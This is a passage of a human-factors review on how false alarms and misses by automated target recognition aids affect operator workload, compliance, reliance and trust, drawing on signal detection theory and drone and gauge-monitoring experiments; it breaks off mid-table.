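# How errors in automated target identification load human operators

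## What a target aid does, the errors it makes and how operator load is measured

A target aid is software that marks, classifies or ranks possible targets in images from a camera, radar or other sensor, for a human operator who makes the final decision. Engineers also call it automatic target recognition or, to stress the operator's role, aided target recognition. The main expected benefit is less work for the operator, because the computer searches every part of every image and the operator looks at what it picks out. How much work it saves depends on its errors. Aids miss some real targets and mark some objects that are not targets. The operator has to find the missed targets and reject the false marks, often while steering a vehicle or answering a radio.

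For example, an operator might watch one video feed from a drone to find military trucks. The aid draws a red box around each object it classifies as a truck, but some of these objects are sheds, boulders or farm trailers. A shed that looks like a truck from above is a distractor, an object that is not a target but competes with targets for the operator's attention. If the aid draws a box around the shed, the shed becomes a flagged distractor, which the operator must look at and dismiss.

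In the doctoral dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) classes software of this kind as diagnostic automation, which interprets raw data and recommends a conclusion. The operator still decides what to do and remains responsible for the outcome.

### Scores, the threshold and four outcomes

For each object in the frame the aid computes a score, which rises with the object's resemblance to a truck. The aid marks every object whose score lies above a fixed value, the threshold. Some sheds score higher than some trucks, so no threshold separates the two groups cleanly. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding from ambiguous evidence, names four possible outcomes:

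- a hit, when the aid marks a real target;
- a miss, when it leaves a real target unmarked;
- a false alarm, when it marks something that is not a target;
- a correct rejection, when it leaves a non-target unmarked.

Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits, but it also turns some correct rejections into false alarms. Raising it does the reverse. The best threshold depends on how badly each type of error affects the operator and the mission.

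Two numbers summarise an aid of this sort. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", measures how far apart the scores of targets and non-targets lie. At a d' of 0 the aid does no better than chance, and Schuler puts near-perfect performance at about 5. Bias, written c, describes where the threshold sits. A positive c means a cautious aid that tends to leave objects unmarked, and a negative c means one that marks freely. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

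d' = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where H is the share of targets that the aid marks (the hit rate), F is the share of non-targets that it marks (the false alarm rate), and z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard bell curve. An aid that marks 80% of trucks and 40% of everything else has a d' of about 1.09 and a c of about −0.29. Moving the threshold changes c and leaves d' where it was. To raise d', engineers need a better sensor or a better algorithm.

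### Why most marks can be wrong

Hit rate and false alarm rate give the probability that the aid marks an object, given whether the object is a target. An operator sees the mark first and needs the reverse, the probability that a marked object is a target. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of the aid's marks that are real targets. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unmarked objects that are not targets. Both values depend on prevalence, the share of inspected objects that are targets, much more strongly than most people expect.

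Schuler describes a case with 100 objects, 40 of them targets. The aid produces 32 hits, 8 misses, 24 false alarms and 36 correct rejections. Of the 56 objects it marks, 32 are targets, so PPV is 0.57. Of the 44 it leaves unmarked, 36 are not targets, so NPV is 0.82. A second case uses the same aid at the same threshold on 1,000 objects, of which only 10 are targets.

| | 100 objects, 40 targets | 1,000 objects, 10 targets |
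|---|---|---|
| Hits | 32 | 8 |
| Misses | 8 | 2 |
| False alarms | 24 | 396 |
| Correct rejections | 36 | 594 |
| PPV | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| NPV | 0.82 | 0.997 |
| Share of all objects classified correctly | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Nothing about the software has changed. The false alarms come from the non-targets, and there are now 990 of those instead of 60. With p for prevalence, Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

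PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F).

In the second case the operator has to inspect about 50 boxes for each truck found. At five seconds a box, the 404 boxes take 34 minutes and yield eight trucks. A box doubles the chance that an object is a truck, but only from 1% to 2%. To bring PPV back to 0.57 while still catching eight trucks in ten, the aid could raise only 6 false alarms among the 990 non-targets. That is a false alarm rate of 0.6% instead of 40%, and a d' of about 3.35 instead of 1.09.

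Of the 596 objects without a box, 594 are harmless, so an operator who ignores any one of them will nearly always be right. The other two are trucks, and an operator who wants to find them has to search all 596 objects without help.

Prevalence also affects how well laboratory results apply in the field. Schuler notes that real hazards are usually rare and that experimenters make them more common. Manzey and colleagues, whose 2014 experiments Schuler reviews, held the sensitivity of a simulated alarm at 1.09 and varied only how often real faults occurred. This change alone raised PPV from 0.10 to 0.90 and lowered NPV from 0.98 to 0.41. The same software will therefore seem far better to a volunteer who meets a target on 40% of trials than to an operator in the field.

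Many experimenters use "reliability" for the share of all cases that the aid gets right, which barely changes in the table (0.68 to 0.60) while PPV falls sharply. Others use it for PPV. Setter, Marciano and colleagues used it this way in *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system*, which tested 12 expert radar image analysts from the Israeli Air Force. Each image held 10 to 18 items, some of them targets, and red rectangles stood for the aid's marks. The experimenters told the analysts beforehand whether 80%, 50% or 33% of the rectangles were correct.

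The analysts' own hit rate was 13 percentage points higher at the 80% level than on matching images without rectangles, and their false alarm rate was nearly 10 points higher. At the 33% level, both rates fell. Their d' did not change reliably at any level. The aid changed how willing the analysts were to call something a target (the human counterpart of c), but did not detectably improve their ability to tell targets from other objects. With only twelve analysts and twelve images per condition, the test could have missed a modest gain in sensitivity.

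### Errors in a ranked list

Some aids sort objects by score instead of drawing boxes, and the operator works down the list from the top. These aids have no fixed threshold, but they still make similar errors. A shed near the top of the list acts as a false alarm because the operator spends time on it before reaching the trucks below. A truck ranked below the point where the operator stops looking acts as a miss.

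If the aid ranks the 1,000 objects from the table with the same sensitivity, and the operator has time to check the top 50, those 50 will contain on average about three trucks and 47 distractors. That is several times better than picking 50 objects at random, which would turn up a truck only about half the time, but it still leaves about seven of the ten trucks unseen. To reach eight trucks, the operator would have to check about the first 400 objects in the ranking, which is as much work as checking every box.

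With boxes, the designer fixes the number of misses by setting the threshold, whereas with a list the number depends on how much time the operator has. A busier operator stops sooner and misses trucks that a colleague on a quiet shift would have found, even though the software gave both the same ranking. The operator also has to reject about forty more distractors to reach a truck in 45th place than one in 5th, although both count as found.

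### What operators do with the aid's output

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting on the aid's alert or mark, such as reporting a truck where the aid has drawn a box. Reliance is neither acting nor searching where the aid has marked nothing. A higher PPV makes compliance safer, and a higher NPV makes reliance safer. In Schuler's case of 100 objects, an operator who always complied would report 24 trucks that do not exist, and one who always relied would miss 8 real ones. Researchers dispute whether people adjust the two responses separately, as theory suggests.

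Operators can also cross-check, which means looking at the underlying image or data before accepting what the aid indicates. Schuler, drawing on work by Allendoerfer and colleagues, describes this as adding a second stage to the decision. The operator has to decide whether to verify an alarm as well as whether to follow or ignore it, which takes more mental effort and delays the response. On a video feed, checking the absence of a box takes more work than checking a box, because the operator has to search the whole scene instead of glancing at one known place.

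Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Use of the aid is behaviour, so it does not always reflect trust. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or may accept its boxes without much faith in them because there is no time to check. Counting how often an operator follows the aid is therefore a poor way to measure trust.

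Older work does not always separate compliance and reliance from trust. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* describes them as two possible dimensions of trust. In the experiment, students judged visual signals with the help of a warning indicator, and they kept responding to worthless warnings until the end. They found these warnings hardest to ignore when the indicator was part of the display they were judging. A box drawn around an object in an image is this kind of warning, so some compliance with incorrect boxes may have little to do with trust.

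Lee and See also describe how well trust matches what an aid can do. Overtrust exceeds the aid's abilities, and distrust falls short of them. An operator can also trust one function of a system and not another. With the aid that faces 10 trucks among 1,000 objects, an operator whose trust matched its abilities would have very little trust in any single box but a good deal in the absence of one.

### Three ways to measure workload

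Workload is the share of an operator's limited mental capacity that the tasks take up. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, collected 68 definitions and found none that everyone accepts. *A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* distinguishes task load, which is the amount of work the job gives a person, from workload, which is how the person experiences that work. The 404 boxes are task load, and they would give a trained analyst and a tired novice very different workloads. Researchers can count boxes, but they have to infer workload, which they do in three ways.

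The most common way to measure load is to ask operators to rate it. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* describes how they built it on ratings from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. Its six scales are mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well people think they performed. According to NASA's manual, the person marks each scale on a line with 20 intervals, and the mark is converts to a number from 0 to 100. From each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the person also picks the one that contributed more to the load. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of the ratings times their weights, divided by 15.

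Suppose an operator who has just checked several hundred boxes gives these answers:

| Scale | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Own performance | 40 | 2 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

The weighted score is 990 divided by 15, or 66. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, which here is 52. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies and found 29 that compared the two versions. The plain average was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. She also judged the field a long way from a usable "redline", a score above which workload is too high. Researchers can therefore use the index to show that one aid felt harder to work with than another in the same experiment, but not that a score of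 66 is too much for a drone operator.

People also usually give ratings after the task, and Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, point out that a few peaks can dominate what someone remembers of a long session. Ratings also reflect the number of tasks a person is doing at once more than how strongly those tasks compete for the same mental resources. This is a problem for research on target aids, because that competition is often what the research is studying.

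The second method gives operators a concurrent task and measures how much their performance on it suffers. The task might be keeping a cursor on a moving mark, searching for words or pressing a button at each beep. If performance on this task drops when the aid produces more false alarms, the false alarms have presumably used up capacity that was free before. Of the three methods, this one comes closest to the definition of workload as a share of capacity. It also resembles field conditions, where operators seldom have only one thing to do.

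A secondary task used to measure workload can disturb the main task, and results also depend on skill, as *REVELIO* (2025) notes. Longo and colleagues add that the method detects only large changes in workload. People can also choose which task to protect, so a decline in performance may reflect that choice. A tracking task on a second screen requires operators to look away from the video feed, while responding to a beep does not. An aid that forces long visual searches could therefore severely impair tracking but barely affect responses to beeps.

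**Eye and body measures.** The third method records signals such as pupil size, blinks, heart rate, skin conductance and electrical activity in the brain. It can run throughout a mission without questioning the operator. Pupils widen and the heart speeds up as workload rises, but Longo and colleagues list many other causes. Pupils respond strongly to light, which matters when the operator is watching a changing video image, and they stop responding to workload once a person is overloaded. Heart rate also rises with physical effort. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* describes an experiment with the video game Pong in which pupils were widest at moderate difficulty, so a narrower pupil could mean an easier task or a much harder one.

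### Why the measures disagree

Results from the three methods often do not rise and fall together, as they should if all three measured the same quantity. In *Measuring and reducing surgical staff stress in a realistic operating room setting*, correlations between skin conductance and workload ratings ranged from about −0.06 to 0.35, and none was statistically significant. *Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation* (2025) reports limited agreement between ratings and brain activity in people reading charts, and weak links between ratings, accuracy and response time.

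Matthews and colleagues compared NASA-TLX workload scores with ten measures of performance on demanding tasks. Higher workload was associated with worse performance on only four of them. In one task, which is close to the work of a target aid's operator, 150 people ran a surveillance mission with a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. Overall workload correlated weakly with accuracy at spotting changes (−0.23) and hardly at all with accuracy at spotting threats (−0.02).

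People with more to do can even rate their workload lower. In a driving study, *When Context Dominates* (2026), drivers who did a memory task at the wheel rated mental demand, effort and frustration lower than drivers without the extra task did, and thought they had performed better. Anyone relying on the ratings alone would conclude that the memory task made driving easier.

The measures disagree partly because people compensate. An operator can keep accuracy steady by trying harder, which raises the workload rating. Boredom can also raise ratings. Hart notes that watching for rare events looks undemanding but can produce very high ratings, which matters for any feed where one object in a hundred is a target. Faulty instruments explain some of the remaining disagreement, but Matthews and colleagues doubt that they explain all of it, and suspect that ratings, bodily responses and spare capacity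 are separate things that are all called workload. Hart thinks the six NASA-TLX scales measure one underlying entity because they tend to rise together. They could both be right, since answers on one questionnaire can agree with each other and still fail to match bodily responses or performance on a second task.

The choice of measure can determine whether a study of a target aid finds heavy load. An operator who strains to keep up with 404 boxes but still maintains the radio log will report heavy load on the questionnaire and show none on the log, which is the second task. Another who neglects the log may rate the same shift as manageable.

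## What theory predicts about the load from each kind of error

Measures of workload often disagree, so it helps to work out in advance how much load each kind of error should put on the operator. Most researchers start from Meyer's analysis of how a rational operator would respond to a warning, which treats compliance and reliance as separate responses.

When an operator looks at a box, only PPV matters, because the number of trucks the aid has left unmarked elsewhere has no bearing on that box. Likewise, only NPV matters for an object without a box. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) summarises the argument that compliance should therefore depend on PPV alone and reliance on NPV alone. False alarms lower PPV, which gives the operator a reason to check marked objects, while misses lower NPV, which gives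 the operator a reason to search whatever the aid has left unmarked.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the formal version. They ask how strong the evidence in the image has to be before the operator should report a target. The answer is a likelihood ratio, β: how many times more likely the operator would be to see this image if the object were a target than if it were not. The best values are

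β after a mark = U × (1 − PPV) / PPV

β without a mark = U × NPV / (1 − NPV),

where U is the cost of a false report divided by the cost of a missed target. Each formula contains only one of the two predictive values, which is the independence argument in two lines. With U at 1, the aid described earlier, which catches 80% of targets and marks 40% of everything else, gives these values:

| | 40% of objects are targets | 1% of objects are targets |
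|---|---|---|
| β with no aid | 1.5 | 99 |
| β after a mark | 0.75 | 49.5 |
| β without a mark | 4.5 | 297 |

When targets are common, a mark justifies reporting an object even if it looks slightly more like a shed than a truck. When targets are rare, the operator should still require very strong evidence before reporting a marked object. If missing a truck is ten times as bad as reporting a shed, all the values fall to a tenth. In both columns, the value without a mark is six times the value after one, because this ratio depends only on the aid's hit and false alarm rates, not on the operator's skill or the stakes.

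False alarms and misses do not correspond exactly to PPV and NPV. In the case with 40 targets and 24 false alarms, raising the misses from 8 to 20 lowers PPV from 0.57 to 0.45, because hits fall from 32 to 20 while false alarms stay the same. An experimenter who only adds misses may therefore see compliance fall without having disproved the theory. A fair test has to change one predictive value and hold the other constant.

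### Counting the seconds

Suppose a scene holds 100 objects, 10 of them targets. Checking a marked object takes three seconds, and looking over an unmarked one takes one second. (The times are invented, but marked objects should take longer because they tend to look like targets.)

Suppose 10 of 100 objects are trucks, and an operator takes three seconds to check a marked object and one second to check an unmarked one. An aid with four misses and no false alarms marks six trucks. The operator can accept those marks unchecked but must search the 94 unmarked objects for the other four trucks, which takes 94 seconds. An aid with four false alarms and no misses marks 14 objects. The operator can ignore the other 86 and check only the marked ones, which takes 42 seconds. Four misses therefore take more than twice as long to deal with as four false alarms.

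The operator's time also grows differently with misses than with false alarms. A single miss takes 91 seconds, since the operator does not know where the missed target is and has to search everything. Each further miss adds one second. With false alarms, the operator spends 30 seconds checking the ten real targets and three more on each falsely flagged distractor, so it takes 22 false alarms to use more time than the four misses. This assumes that the operator knows which kind of error the aid makes. An operator who does not know may search for missed targets even when the aid never misses any.

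Most aids make both errors, and when targets are rare the false alarms easily exceed that number. In the case with 10 trucks among 1,000 objects, checking the 404 marks at three seconds each takes about 20 minutes, and the operator spends only 24 seconds of that on the eight trucks among them. Searching the unmarked objects for the last two trucks takes another ten minutes. Checking the marks now takes twice as long as searching the unmarked objects, but it still finds trucks faster, at about two and a half minutes per truck instead of five. Giving all 1,000 objects one second each would take only 17 minutes, but the operator would have to tell sheds from trucks at a glance.

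The time account gives a reason to doubt the common practice of setting the threshold low. Designers usually do this because they assume that misses are worse than false alarms, according to Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. If the designer raises the threshold until the aid catches only half the trucks, the false alarm rate drops to about 14% and the number of marks to about 140. An operator with seven minutes can check them all and find five trucks. With the original threshold, the operator can check only about a third of the marks in that time and finds about three trucks.

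Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the aid and the human as a single detection system. They concluded that the best threshold for the aid alone is not the best for the pair, and that setting the threshold with the operator's workload in mind brings large gains.

### When a distractor pushes out a target

In a ranked list, a false alarm can cause a miss. Suppose there are 15 trucks and the operator has time for ten inspections. With a perfect ranking, the operator sees ten trucks and misses five. If three sheds rank in the top ten, the operator sees seven trucks and misses eight. Each shed wastes an inspection and causes the operator to miss one more truck.

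At a given error rate, this displacement is worst when many targets are waiting. With only six trucks, up to four sheds can rank above them without pushing any out of the top ten, so the sheds only take up time. With ten or more trucks, every shed in the top ten pushes out a truck.

Radiology departments face a version of this problem with software that moves suspicious scans to the front of the reading list. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration modelled such lists in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025). In their simplest arrangement, every flagged scan is read before every unflagged one, so a healthy patient flagged by mistake goes ahead of a sick patient the software did not flag. For brain scans, the software considerably shortened the wait for the conditions it was built to find, but could substantially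 delay patients with other urgent conditions. Reordering the list does not speed up reading, so if all scans take equally long to read, the total time some patients gain equals the total time others lose.

The time that triage software saves depends on more than its accuracy. The models in *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) also include prevalence, the rate at which scans arrive, reading speed and the number of radiologists on duty. Ranking scans saves little time when the reading list is nearly always empty.

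A missed case, by contrast, sinks down the queue as flagged cases arrive above it. The simulation in *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* (2020) included a maximum waiting time, after which a scan moved to the front regardless of its score. This rule works because a scan stays available until someone reads it. On live video, a truck that waits too long may leave the frame before anyone sees it.

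### What the seconds leave out

The time account prices a flagged distractor at three seconds. There are at least three reasons to think that it can cost more.

First, a mark attracts the eye. An object that stands out from its surroundings can draw attention even when it has nothing to do with the task, an effect psychologists call attention capture. *Distractor avoidance and early quitting in visual search* describes a classic experiment by Theeuwes in which people looked for a green circle among other shapes. They were slower when one of the irrelevant shapes was red. A bright box around a shed stands out in the same way, and the operator also has a reason to look at it, since many boxes are right.

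Capture might make people quit searching early as well as delay them. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) starts from earlier evidence that a conspicuous distractor makes people stop searching sooner. If a wrong mark has this effect, people should miss more targets elsewhere in the scene and take less time to declare an empty scene empty. When they do find a target elsewhere, they should take longer, because the mark first drew them to the wrong place. An operator who looks at the boxed shed and gives up early may miss a truck, yet the short search time would make the scene seem easy. Early quitting would also undermine the independence argument, since a false alarm would reduce the searching of unmarked objects.

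Marks that do not single anything out need not have this effect. *Errors in visual search* reviews experiments in which highlighting every letter that could be the target reduced misses and lengthened the search. The time account predicts this result for an aid with no misses and a great many false alarms.

Rejecting a look-alike also takes finer discrimination than rejecting an average object. *Distractor avoidance and early quitting in visual search* illustrates this with the *Where's Waldo* picture books, in which the reader looks for a man in a red-and-white striped shirt among crowds of people and objects with similar stripes. A target aid makes the operator's task more like this because it selects the objects that most resemble targets. For the aid in the table, the average truck scores 1.09 standard deviations above the average non-target, but among the objects the aid marks, the gap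 is only 0.48. An operator who judged by the same features as the aid would therefore find trucks and non-targets less than half as far apart among the marked objects as in general. This disadvantage would not apply to an operator who can use other features, such as tyre tracks or movement.

The operator usually has another task as well. Schuler, drawing on work by Wickens, notes that two tasks can compete for the same stage of processing or the same sense. Checking boxes and watching a flight display, for example, both require the eyes. Each check can also interrupt the other task. If leaving that task and returning to it each take half a second, 14 separate checks take 56 seconds instead of 42, while a single block of searching takes 95 instead of 94. The number of false alarms needed to outweigh four misses then drops from 22 to 14. An audible alarm makes the interruption harder to resist.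 In cockpit experiments, Colcombe found that auditory alerts quickly drew attention to the traffic display at the expense of the other task.

Misses put a different kind of pressure on shared attention. A truck that the aid will miss can appear on live video at any moment, so the operator has to keep glancing at the feed throughout the mission, even during long stretches when the aid marks nothing.

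### When a check is worth its cost

So far the operator has checked every mark. Schuler's dissertation presents a strategy for deciding whether to check at all, and credits it to a working paper by Yang. After a mark, the operator can blindly follow it, blindly ignore it, or cross-check it. In this model, a cross-check always reveals the truth but has a cost, C(check).

Blindly following goes wrong whenever the mark is false, which happens with probability 1 − PPV. Each such error loses the value of a correct rejection, V(CR), and adds the cost of a false alarm, C(FA). Blindly ignoring goes wrong with probability PPV, and each error loses the value of a hit, V(hit), and adds the cost of a miss, C(miss). Checking is the best choice when it costs less than either expected loss, which is when

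C(check) / [V(hit) + C(miss)] < PPV < 1 − C(check) / [V(CR) + C(FA)].

If all four values and costs are equal and the cost of a check is half that amount, the operator should ignore every mark when the probability that a mark is correct is below 0.25, follow every mark when it is above 0.75, and check every mark when it is in between. As the cost of a check rises, the middle range shrinks from both ends. In this example, it disappears once a check costs as much as a false alarm.

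Workload affects C(check), because looking at the image usually does most of its harm by lowering performance on the other task. Schuler measured this loss in a simulated drone mission with 125 students, who could earn up to 10 points a trial for tracking a moving circle and up to 5 for looking for threats. They scored on average 3.97 fewer tracking points on trials where they checked the images. With this loss as C(check), the formula makes checking worthwhile only if PPV is both above 0.794 and below 0.206, which is impossible. The best strategy was therefore to follow every alarm if PPV exceeded 0.5 and otherwise to ignore every alarm.

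The students did not go that far. In the last quarter of the session, the five groups still checked 40% to 65% of alarms on average. They may have been wasting points, and nobody had told them how reliable the aid was. But the estimate of 3.97 is also uncertain, because the students chose when to check, so the trials with and without checks may have differed in other ways.

When the aid searches 1,000 objects that include 10 trucks, its positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.02, meaning that about one in 50 alarms is a truck. Checking an alarm is therefore worthwhile only if finding a truck is worth more than the effort of about 50 checks, which may well be true in a military search. The formula also assumes that one look is enough to identify the object, which may not be true for a blurred image taken from high altitude.

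### Trust as a weight on the aid's evidence

An operator who does look at the image still has to combine what it shows with the aid's verdict. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models this step. It represents the person's evidence and the AI's evidence as two numbers, each positive if the evidence favours one answer and negative if it favours the other. The person multiplies the AI's number by a weight and adds the result to their own number, and the sign of the total determines the answer. Trust is part of that weight. At a trust of 1, the person does not discount the AI's evidence, and at 0.5, they give it half the weight that their beliefs about it would justify.

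The model also includes overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. For example, an operator might suspect that an object is a truck because of its long rectangular outline. If the aid then draws a box around the object because of the same outline, the operator might count the box as a second reason. Kong and colleagues show that this double-counting can make a person less accurate with a weak AI than with none. At 90% overlap, someone who ignores the overlap and trusts the AI fully does worse with the AI than alone if its evidence is less than 80% as informative as their own. At a trust of 0.5, the limit falls to 60%. An aid whose evidence is 70% as informative would therefore make the first person less accurate but the second more accurate.

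Meyer and Kuchar find a similar asymmetry without any overlap. They calculate that an operator with a d' of 1 can reach at most about 1.08 with an aid whose d' is 0.5. An operator who trusts that aid too little misses only a tiny gain, but one who trusts it too much can perform worse than they would alone.

Kong and colleagues fitted their model to data from 315 online workers who answered multiple-choice questions with one of two older chatbots, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. The workers' accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, even though they gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight that would have been rational. In a simulation, a rule with better-calibrated trust gained 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o but lost 1.4 with the weaker Llama, probably because the real workers could judge the chatbot's reasoning and the rule could not. When a target aid draws a box around a shed, it gives the operator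 no reasoning to judge, so these figures may not carry over to target aids.

In this model, trust is closer to behaviour than to the attitude Lee and See describe. It is also a single weight, applied to the AI's evidence whether that evidence is for or against a target, whereas Meyer's analysis has a separate response to each. If operators do use a single weight, false alarms that lower it will make them doubt the aid both when it marks a target and when it does not.

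The model predicts accuracy and leaves out time and effort. It takes the quality of the person's own evidence as given, but people can choose how hard to look. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. An operator who examines a shed less carefully because the system marked it confidently has weaker evidence for overruling the mark.

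### Predictions to test

The independence argument is the easiest of these ideas to test. If an experimenter lowers PPV and holds NPV constant, people should comply less but rely as much as before. Lowering NPV and holding PPV constant should affect only reliance. Wiczorek and colleagues list two other possible outcomes. Each predictive value might affect both responses, which a single weight for trust would produce. Or only one of the two values might affect both, which would suggest that one kind of error more readily causes general doubt about the system than the other.

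Under the time account, a miss-prone aid should worsen performance on a concurrent task throughout, even when the aid marks nothing, because the operator keeps searching. With a false-alarm-prone aid, performance should drop after each mark and recover in between. For equal numbers of errors, the miss-prone aid should reduce performance more overall, unless interruptions are very disruptive or the marked distractors are very hard to reject. Making the concurrent task harder should lead operators to check fewer marks and to follow or ignore the aid entirely.

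If a wrong mark captures attention and ends the search early, the operator should find fewer of the other targets in the scene, even with no time limit. The time account predicts that an operator with no time limit should find as many of them as if the mark were not there, because the mark adds only the time needed to check it.

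## Experiments that measure load with a second task

Most researchers who compare the load from false alarms and misses use a second task. An aid monitors one task while the participant does another without help, often using a joystick to keep a drifting cursor in place. Different groups get different aids, and the experimenters compare how well each group does the unaided task.

The timing of a decline in performance helps to separate reliance from compliance. Worse steering while the aid is silent suggests that people rely on it less. When people comply less, they respond more slowly to an alert by turning to the watched task, or are less likely to accept the alert. Researchers need results from both tasks because a person can keep steering well by neglecting the alerts.

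In several of the best-known experiments, the aid monitors gauges instead of looking for targets, and is meant to alert the operator when a needle leaves its safe range. These experiments can show how people divide their attention when an aid makes errors. But they probably understate the load from misses, because a gauge sits in one known place and the operator can catch a miss with one look instead of searching the whole scene. They also cannot show the harm that flagged distractors may do, and gauge failures are usually far more common in them than targets are in the field.

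### Drone simulations and eye movements

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments with 32 and 24 people, some of them licensed pilots. Each person flew a simulated drone through several mission legs, searched for targets on the way and monitored the aircraft's gauges with an aid. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with worse monitoring of the gauges, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance are relatively independent, as Meyer's analysis implies.

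In a follow-up with a third colleague, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), they described the same data as only partly consistent with independence. False alarms had seemed to reduce reliance as well as compliance, but the measures of the concurrent tasks were too insensitive to show whether they did. Participants in these early simulations also encountered very few errors, typically two or three of the more common kind.

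*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) used an eye-tracking version of the simulation to show where pilots' attention went. The 39 student pilots flew the drone, watched its gauges and looked for small camouflaged targets on the ground. Ten gauge failures occurred over nine mission legs. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A miss-prone aid missed three failures and raised one false alarm, and a false-alarm-prone aid missed one failure and raised three false alarms.

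| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground targets found in quiet periods | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Looking time on the ground image | 50% | 59% | 56% | 46% |
| Looking time on the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Delay from alert to first look at the gauges, busy periods | – | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Gauge failures detected, busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
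| Response time to failures, busy periods | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges more than pilots with no aid. They looked less at the ground and found the fewest targets there, although the differences in targets found were only marginally significant. When an alert sounded, they turned to the gauges as fast as pilots with a perfect aid.

The false-alarm-prone aid had almost the reverse effect. Pilots kept looking at the ground image, but in busy periods they took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert. They then took about seven seconds longer to respond than pilots with the perfect aid, presumably to check that the alert was true. They detected fewer than half of the failures in busy periods, whereas every group detected all of them in quiet periods. All four groups flew the drone about equally well, because the pilots gave priority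 to what they regarded as their main job. Measuring only the flying would therefore have shown no extra load from either aid.

With the false-alarm-prone aid, pilots spent 11% of their time on the gauges, nearly twice as much as with the perfect aid and about as much as with no aid. This fits poorly with the independence argument, because the aid missed only one failure and pilots therefore had little reason to keep checking when it was silent. Wickens and colleagues suspected that the false alarms had made pilots distrust the aid in general.

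Each group had only about ten pilots, and three false alarms among roughly a dozen alerts are a weak basis for a 16-second delay. The experimenters had told the pilots which kind of error to expect, so part of the delay may reflect that warning rather than the pilots' own experience of the aid. The published shares of looking time add up to more than 100% in every group, so the differences between groups are safer to use than the exact values.

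### A larger dose of errors

For a more sensitive test, Dixon and colleagues replaced the drone mission with two continuous tasks and exposed participants to many more errors. Thirty-two students each did 20 practice trials and 80 experimental trials of 30 seconds. In the upper part of the screen, they used a joystick to hold a drifting ball on target. The lower part showed a gauge designed to be hard to read. A bar showed thousands, a needle showed hundreds, and two boxes gave the ideal value and the permitted deviation. If the boxes showed 5,500 and 800, the student had to add the bar and needle readings and judge whether the total lay between 4,700 and 6,300. On half the trials, the needle left the safe range 5 to 12 seconds after the start and stayed outside it until the student pressed a key or the trial ended. The experimenters asked for equal attention to both tasks and paid bonuses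 for performance.

Eight students had no aid, and eight had a perfect one, a synthesised voice that spoke whenever the gauge failed. The other sixteen had aids that were right on 48 of the 80 trials, or 60%. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on all 40 failures but also on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The miss-prone aid gave no false alarms but reported only 8 of the 40 failures. Both had a d' of about 1.4, with the usual small correction for perfect scores, so they differed in threshold, not sensitivity. The false-alarm-prone aid had a PPV of 0.56 and an NPV of 1, and the miss-prone aid had a PPV of 1 and an NPV of 0.56.

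The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so while it was silent, a rational student who knew this would have ignored the gauge and steered as well as a student with the perfect aid.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of failures (d') | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Accepted a true alarm | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
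| Accepted a false alarm | – | – | 35% | – |
| Accepted silence on a normal trial | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Accepted silence when the gauge had failed | – | – | – | 5% |

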